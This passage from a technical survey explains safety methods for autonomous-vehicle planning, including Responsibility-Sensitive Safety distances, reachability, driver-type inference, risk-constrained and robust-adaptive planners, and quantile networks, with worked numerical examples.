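Even with perfect knowledge of the physical limits, a car cannot always avoid a crash. On a motorway with cars on all sides, it cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty of care as formulas for rules such as not hitting the car ahead, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited.

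The rule for following another car starts from a bad but plausible case. The car ahead brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating for its response time t, and then brakes less sharply than the car ahead. To avoid a collision, it needs a distance of at least

d = v_r t + ½At² + (v_r + At)² / (2B) − v_f² / (2B′),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, A is the most that the rear car accelerates while responding, B is the least that it brakes afterwards, and B′ is the hardest that the front car brakes.

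Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with t = 1 second, A = 2 m/s², B = 4 m/s² and B′ = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 26 metres while responding and 91 metres while braking. The front car stops after 39 metres, so the safe distance is 78 metres.

When the distance falls below d, the rear car must accelerate no harder than A during the response time and then brake at B or harder until the distance is safe again, as the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of the model with a machine-checked proof for movement along the lane. The ego vehicle can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

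The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B′. In the example, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² stops after 31 metres instead of 39. A rear car that does only what the rule requires then has 8 metres too little room and hits the front car at about 28 km/h.

A larger B′ would cover more cases but increase the safe distance. In the extreme, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, which raises the safe distance in the example to 117 metres and makes normal traffic impossible. The other parameters affect the distance just as much. Krasowski and colleagues use a similar formula in which both cars brake at 11.5 m/s² and the rear car reacts in 0.32 seconds, which gives a safe distance of only 8 metres at 25 m/s.

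A car cannot determine how hard the car ahead is able to brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values it should assume. The industry standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers a set of common driving situations. For each, it lists the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must include, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. It does not specify the numerical values.

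Considering legal responsibility can also make reachable sets smaller. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes methods that leave out any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. These methods can guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds, but its passengers could still be in a crash that is another driver's fault.

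*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) presents a controller that runs 100 times a second and always keeps an escape manoeuvre available, whatever the other car does. It avoided collisions even when the other driver was trying to cause one. But it handles only one other car, and a car surrounded by traffic on a full motorway may have no escape manoeuvre.

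### Learning inside a predicted margin

Most drivers stay well within their physical limits, so Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, predict what other cars will probably do and add a margin for error. Their ego vehicle has to turn at a junction without traffic lights. It can wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

Isele and colleagues predict the other cars' positions by assuming that each car holds its speed. They draw a region around each predicted position that starts with 2 metres for detection error and widens with time. They fitted the widening to recorded prediction errors, aiming for a margin of six standard deviations. During and after training, a mask removes any action for which the ego vehicle's predicted region would overlap with another car's before the end of the turn.

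The lower bound on the gap is now the predicted gap minus k standard deviations of the prediction error. At the crossing, the predicted gap is 12 metres if the other car holds its speed. If the error four seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 3 metres, setting k to 6 lowers the bound to −6 metres, so the mask blocks the turn.

Isele and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to find the tolerance δ that goes with k. For any distribution, the probability that an error exceeds k standard deviations in either direction is at most 1/k². They halve this bound to 1/(2k²), which is 1.4% for k = 6, because only errors that bring the other car closer are dangerous. Halving is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption, the best general bound is 1/(1 + k²), or 2.7%.

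With several cars the probabilities add up, and for five cars even the halved bound is 7%. Meeting the 0.01% tolerance that Bouton and colleagues used would take a margin of 71 standard deviations for a single car. If the errors followed a bell curve, six standard deviations would reduce the risk to about one in a billion. The real risk depends on how often drivers do something extreme, and recorded errors contain the least information about that.

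Isele and colleagues tighten the bound by assuming that other drivers want to avoid a crash. In their example, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, combining 4 metres from the driver's deliberate control and 3 metres from noise (4² + 3² = 5²). The margin is three standard deviations, or 15 metres. If the driver steers or brakes 8 metres out of the way, noise would have to move the car 23 metres to exceed the margin. That is over seven times the noise's standard deviation, so the bound falls from 5.6% to about 0.9%. But if the driver moves 8 metres closer, 7 metres of noise is enough, and the bound rises to 9%.

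Isele and colleagues assume that other drivers follow a distribution and are not adversarial, and they acknowledge that their safety constraints are weaker than others in the literature.

Each deep Q-network trained on 20,000 simulated turns, in which the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. One network was penalised for every time step in which another car had to brake, and another received a reward that grew with the smallest distance to any car. Neither had a collision during training. By the 3/n rule, 20,000 runs without a collision put the average collision rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to drivers who brake for the ego vehicle whenever they have to.

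The two networks learned different behaviour. Pulling out at the front of a gap, well ahead of the next car, is the best way to avoid making others brake, while aiming for the middle keeps the greatest distance. Once the mask allowed the turn, the distance network often waited a little if traffic was sparse and went at once if it was dense. After about 7,000 training runs, it had mostly stopped passing within 10 metres of other cars, though it ran out of time more often. A hand-written rule with a wider fixed margin did much worse. Isele and colleagues also tried the distance network on a real car making left turns in Mountain View, California, but report no figures for that test.

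### Working out what kind of driver it is

A safety margin based on past forecasting errors for all drivers is too wide for a predictable driver and too narrow for an erratic one. Observing a driver for a few seconds can help to tell which type they are.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer make this inference on the freeway with a particle filter. For each car in view, the filter holds 5,000 guesses at the eight driver parameters, and every 0.75 seconds it checks their predictions of the car's speed and lane. A guess's weight falls linearly as its speed error grows, reaching zero when the error is too large for random variation in driving to explain. A wrong lane-change prediction multiplies the weight by 0.05. The filter then draws a new set of guesses, in which those with higher weights appear more often.

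The initial guesses lie between the timid and aggressive values in the table of drivers. To test what happens when real drivers fall outside this range, Sunberg and Kochenderfer widened the range of the simulated drivers by factors of up to two but left the planner's range unchanged. At a factor of two, the preferred time gap ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of from 1 to 2. The planner performed considerably worse, both in absolute terms and compared with a planner that knew the true parameters. When the simulated drivers varied less than the planner assumed, there was little or no loss. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that the assumed range should be wider than the real one.

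Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, build a wide range into the method itself. An expert who lists types such as "gives way" and "takes way" may leave something out, and recorded data rarely contain emergencies. They start instead from a physical quantity, such as the gap another driver wants to leave at the crossing, and take every value that is physically possible. They divide this range into K intervals and treat each one as a driver type. The planner chooses the action with the highest value of

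Σ P(type k | behaviour so far) · (worst outcome within type k).

With a single type, this is pure worst-case planning. As the types become narrower, it approaches an ordinary average over drivers.

In a simplified crossing with nine vehicles, pure worst-case planning usually ran out of time. With 16 types, the planner had no collisions in 200 runs and, when the other drivers were as likely to go first as to give way, succeeded as often as one that knew their true behaviour. A planner that averaged within each type instead of taking the worst case had a few collisions. More than 16 types made the results worse, probably because the estimated probabilities became unstable. (A car can also do without types and estimate a region of parameter values, as the next section describes.)

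### Limiting the time spent too close

A planner with beliefs about driver types still needs a limit on risk. Collisions themselves are too rare to serve, since human drivers have them with a probability of only around 10⁻⁷. Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, limit something more common, the share of time that the ego vehicle spends closer to another car than the safe distance:

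E[ time closer than the safe distance / total time ] ≤ δ.

Here the tolerance δ is a share of driving time. Suppose the planner predicts a future with probability 0.3 in which the car is too close for two steps out of three, another with probability 0.3 in which it is too close for one step out of three, and a third with probability 0.1 in which it is too close for one step out of two. In all other futures it keeps its distance. The risk is then 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35.

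For each decision, the planner simulates 20,000 futures, drawing a type for every other driver from its current beliefs. It raises the penalty for being too close while the estimated risk is above the limit δ and lowers it while the risk is below δ. A separate penalty keeps the collision risk near zero. The planner may also choose at random between actions so that their average risk meets the limit. At δ = 0.2, it could choose an action with a risk of 0.5 40% of the time and one with no risk the rest of the time.

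Bernhard and Knoll tested the planner in two dense-traffic scenarios, joining a freeway and turning left across two occupied lanes, with 100 runs each. On the freeway, the share of time spent too close matched the limit closely when δ was below 0.8. The match was worse in the left turn because the car often did not enter the junction when the limit was low. For planners that put the same concerns into the reward, the observed risk had no clear relation to the intended risk.

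At δ = 0.6 and above, the planner began to collide. A version given the other drivers' true behaviour never did, so the errors must have come from the driver types. The 16 types differed only in their preferred time gap, which ranged from 0 to 4 seconds and more than covered the true range of 0.5 to 2 seconds. But every type had a desired speed of 11 m/s, while the simulated drivers' desired speeds ranged from 8 to 14 m/s, and those drivers also varied in three other parameters. With a low δ, the safe distance compensated for such errors.

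Bernhard and Knoll suggest a limit of at most 0.4 to prevent collisions on the freeway. They point out that human drivers are too close roughly 10% to 40% of the time when changing lanes. The planner is not yet fast enough for a real car.

### When no type fits

Bayes' rule compares driver types only with one another, so the ego vehicle can become confident in a type that fits poorly. Suppose it expects an oncoming car's speed after one second to be 10, 12 or 13.5 m/s, depending on whether the driver brakes, holds speed or accelerates, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The car actually accelerates at 3 m/s², twice the highest rate assumed for any type, and reaches 15 m/s. That speed is three standard deviations from the prediction for the accelerating type and six from the prediction for the type that holds speed. The ego vehicle therefore becomes more than 99.9% certain that the driver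 is the accelerating type. Over the next three seconds, it would underestimate how far the car travels by about 7 metres.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) adds an estimate of how well the whole model fits. In the model, a person takes action u with probability proportional to exp(c · Q(u)), where Q(u) is how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. A large c makes the best action almost certain, while c = 0 makes all actions equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat c as the robot's confidence in its model, whereas psychologists use it to describe how rational a person is. The robot updates its belief about c after every observation and gradually discounts old evidence so that the estimate can change again.

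They tested this with a small drone, using 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people walked straight to a goal that had been programmed into the drone, estimating c made little difference. When people walked around a coffee spill that had not been programmed in, the drone that estimated c kept a greater distance than drones with a fixed high or low confidence, and it arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal that had not been programmed in, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that estimated c was several seconds faster.

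The drone planned for a collision risk of at most 1%, but its estimate was optimistic because it used the risk at the single most dangerous moment instead of the risk over the whole path. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the drone keeps replanning. They also assume that people do not react to the drone.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea to cars. A neural network forecasts the other driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve, and the ego vehicle divides the standard deviation by √c, where c is its confidence in the forecast. The ego vehicle starts by giving equal probability to full confidence, c = 1, and a low value that the designer chooses. Suppose the low value is 0.1. If the driver's next action is three standard deviations from the forecast mean, the probability of low confidence rises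 to 95%. The average value of c drops to about 0.15, which makes the forecast 2.6 times as wide. If the action matches the mean exactly, the probability of full confidence rises to 76%.

The ego vehicle then cuts off the unlikely ends of the bell curve and computes a reachable set from the actions that remain. The set is small while the driver behaves as expected and grows after the driver does something unexpected. Computing a new set on the road would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal train a network in advance to give the reachable set for any level of confidence. In one of their simulations, the other driver makes an unexpected U-turn at a junction. The ego vehicle detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would with fixed confidence, and stops before the line instead of crashing.

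This works only if the driver does something unusual early enough. If a driver at the crossing holds speed for a second and then accelerates hard, that first second will have made the ego vehicle more confident in the wrong forecast. By the time the forecast widens, the ego vehicle may already be in the oncoming lane.

Recent planners try to get the evidence sooner by prompting other drivers to react. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) keeps beliefs about a driver's broad intention and exact motion. Its car makes small probing movements to see how the driver responds, within a limit on CVaR. (A later section covers how to forecast drivers who change their behaviour in response.) *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) also adjusts the CVaR limit to how certain the planner expects to be about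 the driver's traits. This avoids the fixed, cautious constraints that, according to Li and colleagues, most safety filters still use. But a planner can be certain about traits that fit the driver badly. With the driver who reached 15 m/s, a planner of this kind could relax its limit because it was 99.9% sure of the wrong type.

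## Learning driver parameters and planning for the worst case

A planner can avoid relying on a list of driver types by keeping every parameter value consistent with a driver's past behaviour and planning for the worst of them. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020) take this approach in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*. Their planner estimates a confidence region for each driver's parameters θ from data, computes upper and lower limits on where each car can be, scores each plan by the worst outcome within those limits, and searches for the plan with the best score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan's true value is no lower than its score.

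The other drivers follow a linear rule:

acceleration = θ₁ · (v₀ − v) − θ₂ · (closing speed) − θ₃ · (shortfall in the gap)

The first term draws the car toward the speed limit v₀. The second makes it brake when it is closing on the car ahead, and the third when the gap is shorter than d₀ + vT. Two more parameters govern how the car steers back to the centre of its lane. The planner takes v₀, d₀ and T from the traffic rules and has to learn only how strongly each driver reacts. (In the Intelligent Driver Model, the desired speed and time gap differ between drivers too.)

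For a car alone on the road, only the first term matters. If x is the car's speed above the limit, the rule becomes

ẋ = −θx + ω,

where ẋ is the car's acceleration and ω is a disturbance within known limits. This one-dimensional case is enough to follow the method with numbers.

### Estimating the parameters

Suppose the ego vehicle knows x exactly and measures the acceleration with a random error of standard deviation σ. Each reading y is then −θx plus noise. Regularised least squares chooses the θ that minimises

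Σ (yₙ + θxₙ)² / σ² + λθ²,

where the λ term keeps the estimate from running to extremes when there are few readings. The solution is

θ̂ = −(1/H) · Σ xₙyₙ / σ², with H = λ + Σ xₙ² / σ².

H measures how much information the readings contain. Leurent and colleagues extend a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári to show how far the estimate can be from the truth. In one dimension, with probability at least 1 − δ,

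|θ̂ − θ| ≤ β / √H, with β = √(2 ln(√(H/λ) / δ)) + S√λ,

where S is a limit on the size of θ that the designer knows in advance. The bound holds for every number of readings at once, so the ego vehicle can update the region after each reading without adding to δ.

If σ = 0.5 m/s², λ = 1, S = 2 and δ = 5%, and the car's speed stays about 1 m/s above or below the limit, the region extends 0.80 to either side of the estimate after 10 readings, 0.50 after 28, 0.27 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. An estimate of 1 after 28 readings therefore gives a region from 0.5 to 1.5.

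A stricter tolerance widens the region only slightly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 28 readings, lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% widens the region from 0.50 to 0.64 on either side. Chebyshev's inequality required a margin of 71 standard deviations for the same 0.01%. The difference arises because the region relies on a stronger assumption, that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve.

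The readings also have to be informative. Each one adds x²/σ² to H, so readings of a driver who is already at the speed limit add no information about θ. Suppose a driver with θ = 1 starts 1 m/s above the limit and eases back to it once, while the ego vehicle takes ten readings a second. The region will always extend more than 1.0 to either side, however long the readings continue.

With several parameters, H is a matrix and the region is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that the data determine well. The next step needs a region with corners, so Leurent and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a box meant to enclose it. Their simpler formula sizes the box using the largest eigenvalue of H, which corresponds to the direction with the most information, where the ellipsoid is narrowest. The box can therefore cut off part of the ellipsoid, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold.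 A second formula, in their appendix, follows the ellipsoid's axes and encloses all of it.

### From parameters to limits on motion

The planner now needs two limits, x_lo and x_hi, that contain x at every future time for any θ in the region and any permitted disturbance. *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (Leurent, Efimov and colleagues, 2019) shows that the obvious way to compute them fails even in one dimension. In its example, x starts between 1.0 and 1.1, θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and ω is between −0.1 and 0.1.

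The simple predictor takes the extremes of θx over the whole interval. While both limits are positive, this gives

rate of x_lo = −1.5 · x_hi − 0.1
rate of x_hi = −0.5 · x_lo + 0.1

Each limit depends on the other. At the start, x_lo falls as if a car 1.0 m/s over the speed limit could slow down as hard as a car 1.1 m/s over. This error is small at first, but it widens the interval, which makes the error larger. After 0.6 seconds x_lo drops below zero, and from then on each limit pushes the other away. The interval grows more than fourfold every second, although any real driver in the example would settle close to the speed limit.

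The improved predictor splits the effect of θ into a fixed part, −1.5x, and an uncertain remainder between 0 and 1 times x. It applies the fixed part to each limit separately:

rate of x_lo = −1.5 · x_lo − 0.1
rate of x_hi = −1.5 · x_hi + 1.0 · x_hi + 0.1 = −0.5 · x_hi + 0.1

(Once x_lo is negative, its rate becomes −0.5 · x_lo − 0.1.) The true x cannot escape. If it ever touched x_lo, its own rate of change would be at least that of x_lo, so it could not cross, and the same argument applies to x_hi. Solving both pairs of equations gives these intervals for x, in m/s:

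| Time | Simple predictor | Improved predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 1 s | −0.7 to 1.2 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| 2 s | −4.5 to 4.6 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
| 3 s | −21 to 21 | −0.09 to 0.40 |

In real traffic, x is a list of positions, speeds and headings, and the fixed part is a matrix. The argument about crossing then works only if raising one quantity never lowers the rate of change of another. Traffic does not meet this condition, because a car brakes harder when it is further forward and so closer to the car ahead. Leurent and colleagues therefore change to coordinates in which the condition holds, compute the limits there, and convert them back.

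In their highway simulation, the simple predictor's two-second forecast for one car soon covered the whole road. In earlier work, they had delayed this by cutting the parameter region into small pieces, which took a lot of computation. With the improved predictor, the forecast stayed narrow enough for the ego vehicle to plan an overtaking manoeuvre. When the ego vehicle cut in front of the other car, the forecast for that car widened because the model includes how drivers react to the car ahead.

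The method also bounds the gap in the left turn, where the oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling 1.9 m/s below the 50 km/h limit. If θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and disturbances are at most 0.1 m/s², the car travels at most 54.6 metres in four seconds, which leaves a gap of at least 5.4 metres. The reachable set under the same speed limit gives a lower bound of 4.9 metres. The turn needs a gap of 5 metres, so the new bound allows the ego vehicle to go.

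### Scoring a plan by its worst case

At each future step n, the planner takes the lowest reward among all traffic states within the limits. In the driving experiment, which uses the reward from Leurent's thesis, a step scores 0 if any state within the limits is a collision. The plan's surrogate value, V_sur, is the sum of these lowest rewards, each weighted by γⁿ.

The surrogate value stands in for the robust value V_rob, the plan's total reward under the single worst combination of parameters in the region and permitted disturbances. The true value V is the plan's expected total reward with the drivers' real parameters. The theorem states that

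V_sur ≤ V_rob ≤ V,

and the proof is short:

1. Choose any θ in the confidence region and any permitted disturbance. At every step, the resulting traffic state lies within the predicted limits.
2. Its reward at that step is therefore at least the lowest reward within the limits.
3. Adding up the weighted rewards gives a total of at least V_sur.
4. This holds for every choice in step 1, including the worst one, so V_rob is at least V_sur.
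5. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real θ is in the region. Every total that can then occur is at least V_rob, so the average of those totals, V, is too.

The first inequality can be loose, because the surrogate takes the lowest reward at each step, and these may come from different drivers. Suppose a plan earns rewards of 0.5 and then 1 with one driver, and 1 and then 0.5 with another. Ignoring the discount, the total is 1.5 with either driver, but the surrogate takes 0.5 at both steps, so its total is 1.

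If a plan has no possible collision at any step within the limits, with probability at least 1 − δ it will not cause one in reality. But the planner looks for the plan with the highest score, which may include a possible collision. With γ = 0.9, driving slowly forever (0.5 per step) scores 5.0, while driving at full speed for seven steps (1 per step), followed by a possible collision and no further reward, scores 5.2. The planner would start on the faster plan. One step later, the possible collision is six steps away, the faster plan scores only 4.7, and the planner slows down. This is safe only if slowing down at that point still prevents the collision.

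Leurent also points out that worst-case planning cannot distinguish a likely collision from a very unlikely one when every action could lead to a collision under some parameters in the region.

### Searching for the best plan

The ego vehicle in the experiment follows a fixed path and chooses only between going faster, holding its speed and going slower. Even so, there are 243 possible sequences of five actions. The planner uses an existing algorithm, optimistic planning, to decide which sequences to extend. For a sequence of length h it calculates

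(sum of the weighted lowest rewards so far) + γʰ / (1 − γ),

where the last term assumes a reward of 1 at every later step. No continuation can score higher than this. The planner repeatedly extends the sequence with the highest such limit, which leads it further along promising plans and leaves poor ones unexplored. Trying every sequence of five actions would take 121 extensions, and the experiments allowed K = 100 per decision.

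The car carries out the first action, adds the new observation to its data and plans again. However, each search treats the action sequence as fixed and assumes the confidence region will not change. Unlike a POMDP planner, the planner therefore does not account for the value of the information an action would provide, so the car will not edge forward just to see how a driver responds.

### How far the plan can fall short

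Leurent and colleagues also limit how much reward this caution can cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the true value of the best action and the surrogate value of the chosen one is at most

Δ_ω + O(β² / λ_min(H)) + O(K^(−log(1/γ) / log κ)).

The second term is the estimation error. The smallest eigenvalue of H, λ_min(H), measures the information in the direction the data determine worst. If the drivers keep behaving in informative ways, this term falls roughly as log(N)/N, where N is the number of readings.

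The third term is the planning error, which falls with more computation. The rate depends on κ, a number between 1 and the number of actions that is larger when many plans are nearly as good as the best. With γ = 0.9, ten times as much computation reduces this term by only a fifth if κ = 3, but by about three quarters if κ = 1.2.

More data cannot remove Δ_ω, the cost of allowing for disturbances. The one-dimensional case shows why. The full planner uses the current estimate θ̂ for the fixed part of the predictor. If the region extends r to either side of θ̂, then once the interval contains zero its width changes at the rate

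−(θ̂ − 2r) · width + 0.2.

If θ̂ = 1, then after 28 readings (r = 0.5) the first term is zero and the interval keeps widening by 0.2 m/s every second. After 100 readings (r = 0.27), its width settles at 0.44 m/s, and after 1,000 (r = 0.09), at 0.24 m/s. Even if θ were known exactly, the width would not fall below 0.2 m/s, because ω can raise or lower the car's speed at any moment.

The bound on lost reward requires predictions that remain stable and a reward that changes gradually with the traffic state. The driving reward fails the second condition because it jumps to 0 at a collision. The faster rate for the bound's second term also requires drivers to keep revealing their parameters, for instance by repeatedly changing lanes or braking behind someone. Leurent concedes that his simulations meet neither this condition nor the one on the reward. The inequality V_sur ≤ V_rob ≤ V needs none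 of these conditions, so the safety argument holds even where the bound on lost reward does not apply.

### Unknown routes

The linear rule describes how a driver steers back to the centre of a lane, so the planner can use it only if the driver's lane is known. At an intersection, it is uncertain whether an oncoming car will turn. No single θ covers both routes, so Leurent and colleagues use a separate model for each possible route of each car.

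For each model, the planner computes the set of accelerations consistent with the confidence region and the limits on disturbance and noise. It rejects the model if the next reading falls outside this set. In the one-dimensional case with θ between 0.5 and 1.5, a car 1 m/s over the limit should slow down at between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s². If disturbance and noise together can shift the reading by at most 0.3 m/s² in either direction, the planner rejects the model when it measures the car speeding up at 0.5 m/s².

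This test needs hard limits on the noise, but the experiments use Gaussian noise, which has none. With limits at three standard deviations, a correct model would have about a 24% chance of failing on at least one of 100 independent readings. Rejecting the true route would remove the protection the method is supposed to give.

The planner must then choose a plan that works for all the remaining models. It might seem enough to solve the problem separately for each model and choose the first action whose worst value is highest. Leurent gives a counterexample with two models and two decisions. Applied to the left turn, it could look like this:

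| Plan | Oncoming car goes straight | Oncoming car turns off |
|---|---|---|
| Pull out, then stop | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out, then drive on | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | ½ | ½ |

Solving each model separately can overestimate the value of pulling out. In either model, pulling out is worth 1 because the ego vehicle can always follow it with the right second action, so its worst value is 1 and it appears better than waiting. But the right second action is different in each model, and if the ego vehicle still doesn't know the route when it has to choose, either choice could give it 0. The QMDP approximation led to the same mistake with the motorcycle that might pass in front or behind.

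The correct method follows each complete action sequence under every model, takes the lowest total, and only then compares sequences:

max over plans of ( min over models of the total reward )

Both plans that begin by pulling out have a lowest total of 0, so waiting is better, with a lowest total of ½. This version compares whole totals instead of mixing the worst steps of different models, and with enough computation it finds the exact robust value. The combined planner uses this version for the routes and the looser surrogate for the continuous parameters. Each extension of the search tree then requires one simulation per model, so covering every combination of three routes for three cars would require 27 simulations.

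Waiting is right only if the oncoming car's route stays hidden. If the car will signal or slow down within the next second, pulling out has a value of 1 and the robust planner's choice to wait is too cautious. The planner can correct this when it replans, if the gap is still there.

### The intersection experiment

Leurent and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated intersection without giving it the other drivers' routes or parameters. They compared it with an ideal planner that had the true model, and with two ordinary planners that treated the best estimate of θ as correct. One of these two was given every car's route, and the other inferred the routes by picking the model with the smallest prediction error. They also tested a deep Q-network trained by trial and error over 3,000 episodes, and ran each method 100 times.

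| Planner | Collisions | Worst return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true model | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Told the routes, estimates θ | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Guesses the routes, estimates θ | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Robust planner | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Trained deep Q-network | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The robust planner's average return was 0.2 points lower than that of the planner given the routes, but its worst run was 1.6 points better. It beat both the planner that guessed the routes and the deep Q-network on all three measures. The deep Q-network also had about 1,058 collisions during training. The robust planner needed no training episodes but, unlike the network, it started with the form of the driver model and a map of the possible routes.

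Guessing the routes caused far more collisions than estimating θ. The two ordinary planners differed only in whether they knew the routes, and the collision rate rose from 4% for the planner that knew them to 33% for the one that guessed. Leurent and colleagues did not test a planner that considered every route but used a single estimate of θ. Such a test would show how many of the remaining collisions the confidence region prevents.

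With only 100 runs, the robust planner's true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. The comparison with the ordinary planner's 4% is also weak, because if two equally safe planners had four collisions between them, one planner would have all four about 12% of the time. A second experiment, in which a simulated object had to reach a goal among obstacles with unknown friction, provides some support. The robust planner again had no collisions in 100 runs, while the ordinary planner had four. If the planners were equally safe, the same one would have all eight collisions less than 1% of the time.

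The paper gives δ as 0.9 for both experiments. Under its definition of δ, this guarantees only that the confidence region contains the true parameters at least 10% of the time. Leurent and colleagues may have meant 90% confidence, since they call δ the "confidence level". If they did use 0.9, the stated guarantee does little to explain why there were no collisions. The extra safety margin elsewhere in the method, such as limits that are wider than necessary, explains more.

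### If the assumptions fail

The drivers in the intersection test obeyed the same kind of rule that the planner used to predict them. Leurent doubts that a linear model can describe human driving accurately. Under the rule, for example, every driver tends toward the speed limit, which human drivers do not always do. If the oncoming driver at the crossing wants to go at 60 km/h instead of 50, then with θ between 0.5 and 1.5 and no disturbance, the car covers between 59 and 64 metres in four seconds, well beyond the predicted maximum of 54.6. The gap shrinks to 1 metre at best, and at worst the car is past the crossing point while the ego vehicle is still there.

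The test for rejecting models could detect this driver, because the car would pass 50 km/h and keep accelerating. With θ = 1, the car passes 50 km/h after about half a second. The ego vehicle may already have pulled out by then, and it can plan for a faster driver only if the designer has included a model of one.

The disturbance limits could in principle cover such differences. A driver with θ = 1 who wants to drive 1 m/s above the speed limit behaves as if a constant disturbance of 1 m/s² were acting on the car. The disturbances in the experiments stayed within ±0.1. Raising the disturbance limit to 1 would make the interval in the one-dimensional case at least ten times as wide, however much data the planner had.

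The confidence region also relies on the noise being independent from one reading to the next. A driver who glances at a phone may drift for a second or more, which affects at least ten consecutive readings if the ego vehicle takes ten a second. A hundred readings could then contain about as much information as ten independent ones. In that case, the region should extend 0.80 to either side of the estimate, but the formula would give 0.27. The estimate also weights old and new readings equally, so it adjusts slowly if a driver becomes more impatient.

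The other major assumption is that the planner, although it measures accelerations with noise, knows the exact position and speed of every car. Its intervals therefore start with a width of zero. In its present form, the method accounts for uncertainty about the driver but not about the traffic state. At the crossing, allowing for three standard deviations of sensor error (9 metres) lowers the bound on the gap from 5.4 metres to −3.6, which rules out the turn.

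A companion paper, *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020), removes part of this restriction by allowing errors in the measured state within known limits. The interval starts with the width of those limits. The estimate of θ becomes harder to improve, because errors that are only known to be bounded could all point in the same direction, so averaging more readings is not guaranteed to reduce the error. The confidence region shrinks only when a new region covers only part of the old one, since the true θ must lie in both.

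They tested this version on keeping a car in its lane with unknown tyre friction and no other traffic. It also needs a measurement, however inaccurate, of every relevant quantity, so the designer would still have to add phantoms for hidden road users.

### Learning what a driver does instead of why

Some later work learns directly which accelerations and steering movements another vehicle uses, without a driver rule. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (2024) estimates this set of control inputs while driving and assumes nothing about how often each input occurs. It then computes where the other vehicle could go if it kept using inputs from that set. In one test, the predictor used a linear motion model, while the simulated vehicle followed a more realistic nonlinear one.

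Suppose the oncoming driver at the crossing has so far kept between braking at 1 m/s² and accelerating at 0.5 m/s². If the driver stays within that range, the car covers at most 52 metres in four seconds, which leaves a gap of 8 metres. The calculation needs no speed limit, so it still holds for a driver who wants to go at 60 km/h, as long as the acceleration stays in the range. But the driver may later accelerate harder than in the last few seconds. The accelerating driver from the earlier example, at 1.5 m/s², would leave no gap.

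*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines contingency planning, in which the car prepares a fallback alongside its main plan, with reachable sets learned while driving. At the crossing, a fallback would let the ego vehicle start to pull out based on a narrow forecast, as long as it could still stop before the oncoming lane if the other driver accelerated harder than before.

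## Learned uncertainty estimates and training on hostile traffic

A planner with a driver model predicts how the oncoming car will move, then works out what will happen if the ego vehicle turns. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can skip the prediction. After enough simulated turns, a network can estimate how well turning tends to go from a given position without parameters θ for the other driver. The driver's intentions and the motorcycle behind the truck then show up only as variation in the outcome. An ordinary value network learns only the average outcome, so it needs additions to represent this variation and to detect situations unlike those in its training.

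### Learning the distribution of returns

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) builds on a method in which a network takes a state, an action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs Z_τ(s, a), an estimate of the τ-quantile of the return (the total discounted reward from that point on). The average of Z_τ over all τ is the expected return, and the average over τ from 0 to δ is the return's CVaR at level δ. If the estimates are accurate, the return falls below Z_0.05(s, a) 5% of the time.

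Training compares each estimate with the situation one step later. If the car receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the error is

e = r + γ Z_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a),

where τ′ is another random number and a′ is the action with the best average return in s′. The penalty for an error has weight τ if the estimate was too low and 1 − τ if it was too high. At τ = 0.1, overestimating costs nine times as much as underestimating by the same amount, which pushes the estimate down until only a tenth of outcomes lie below it.

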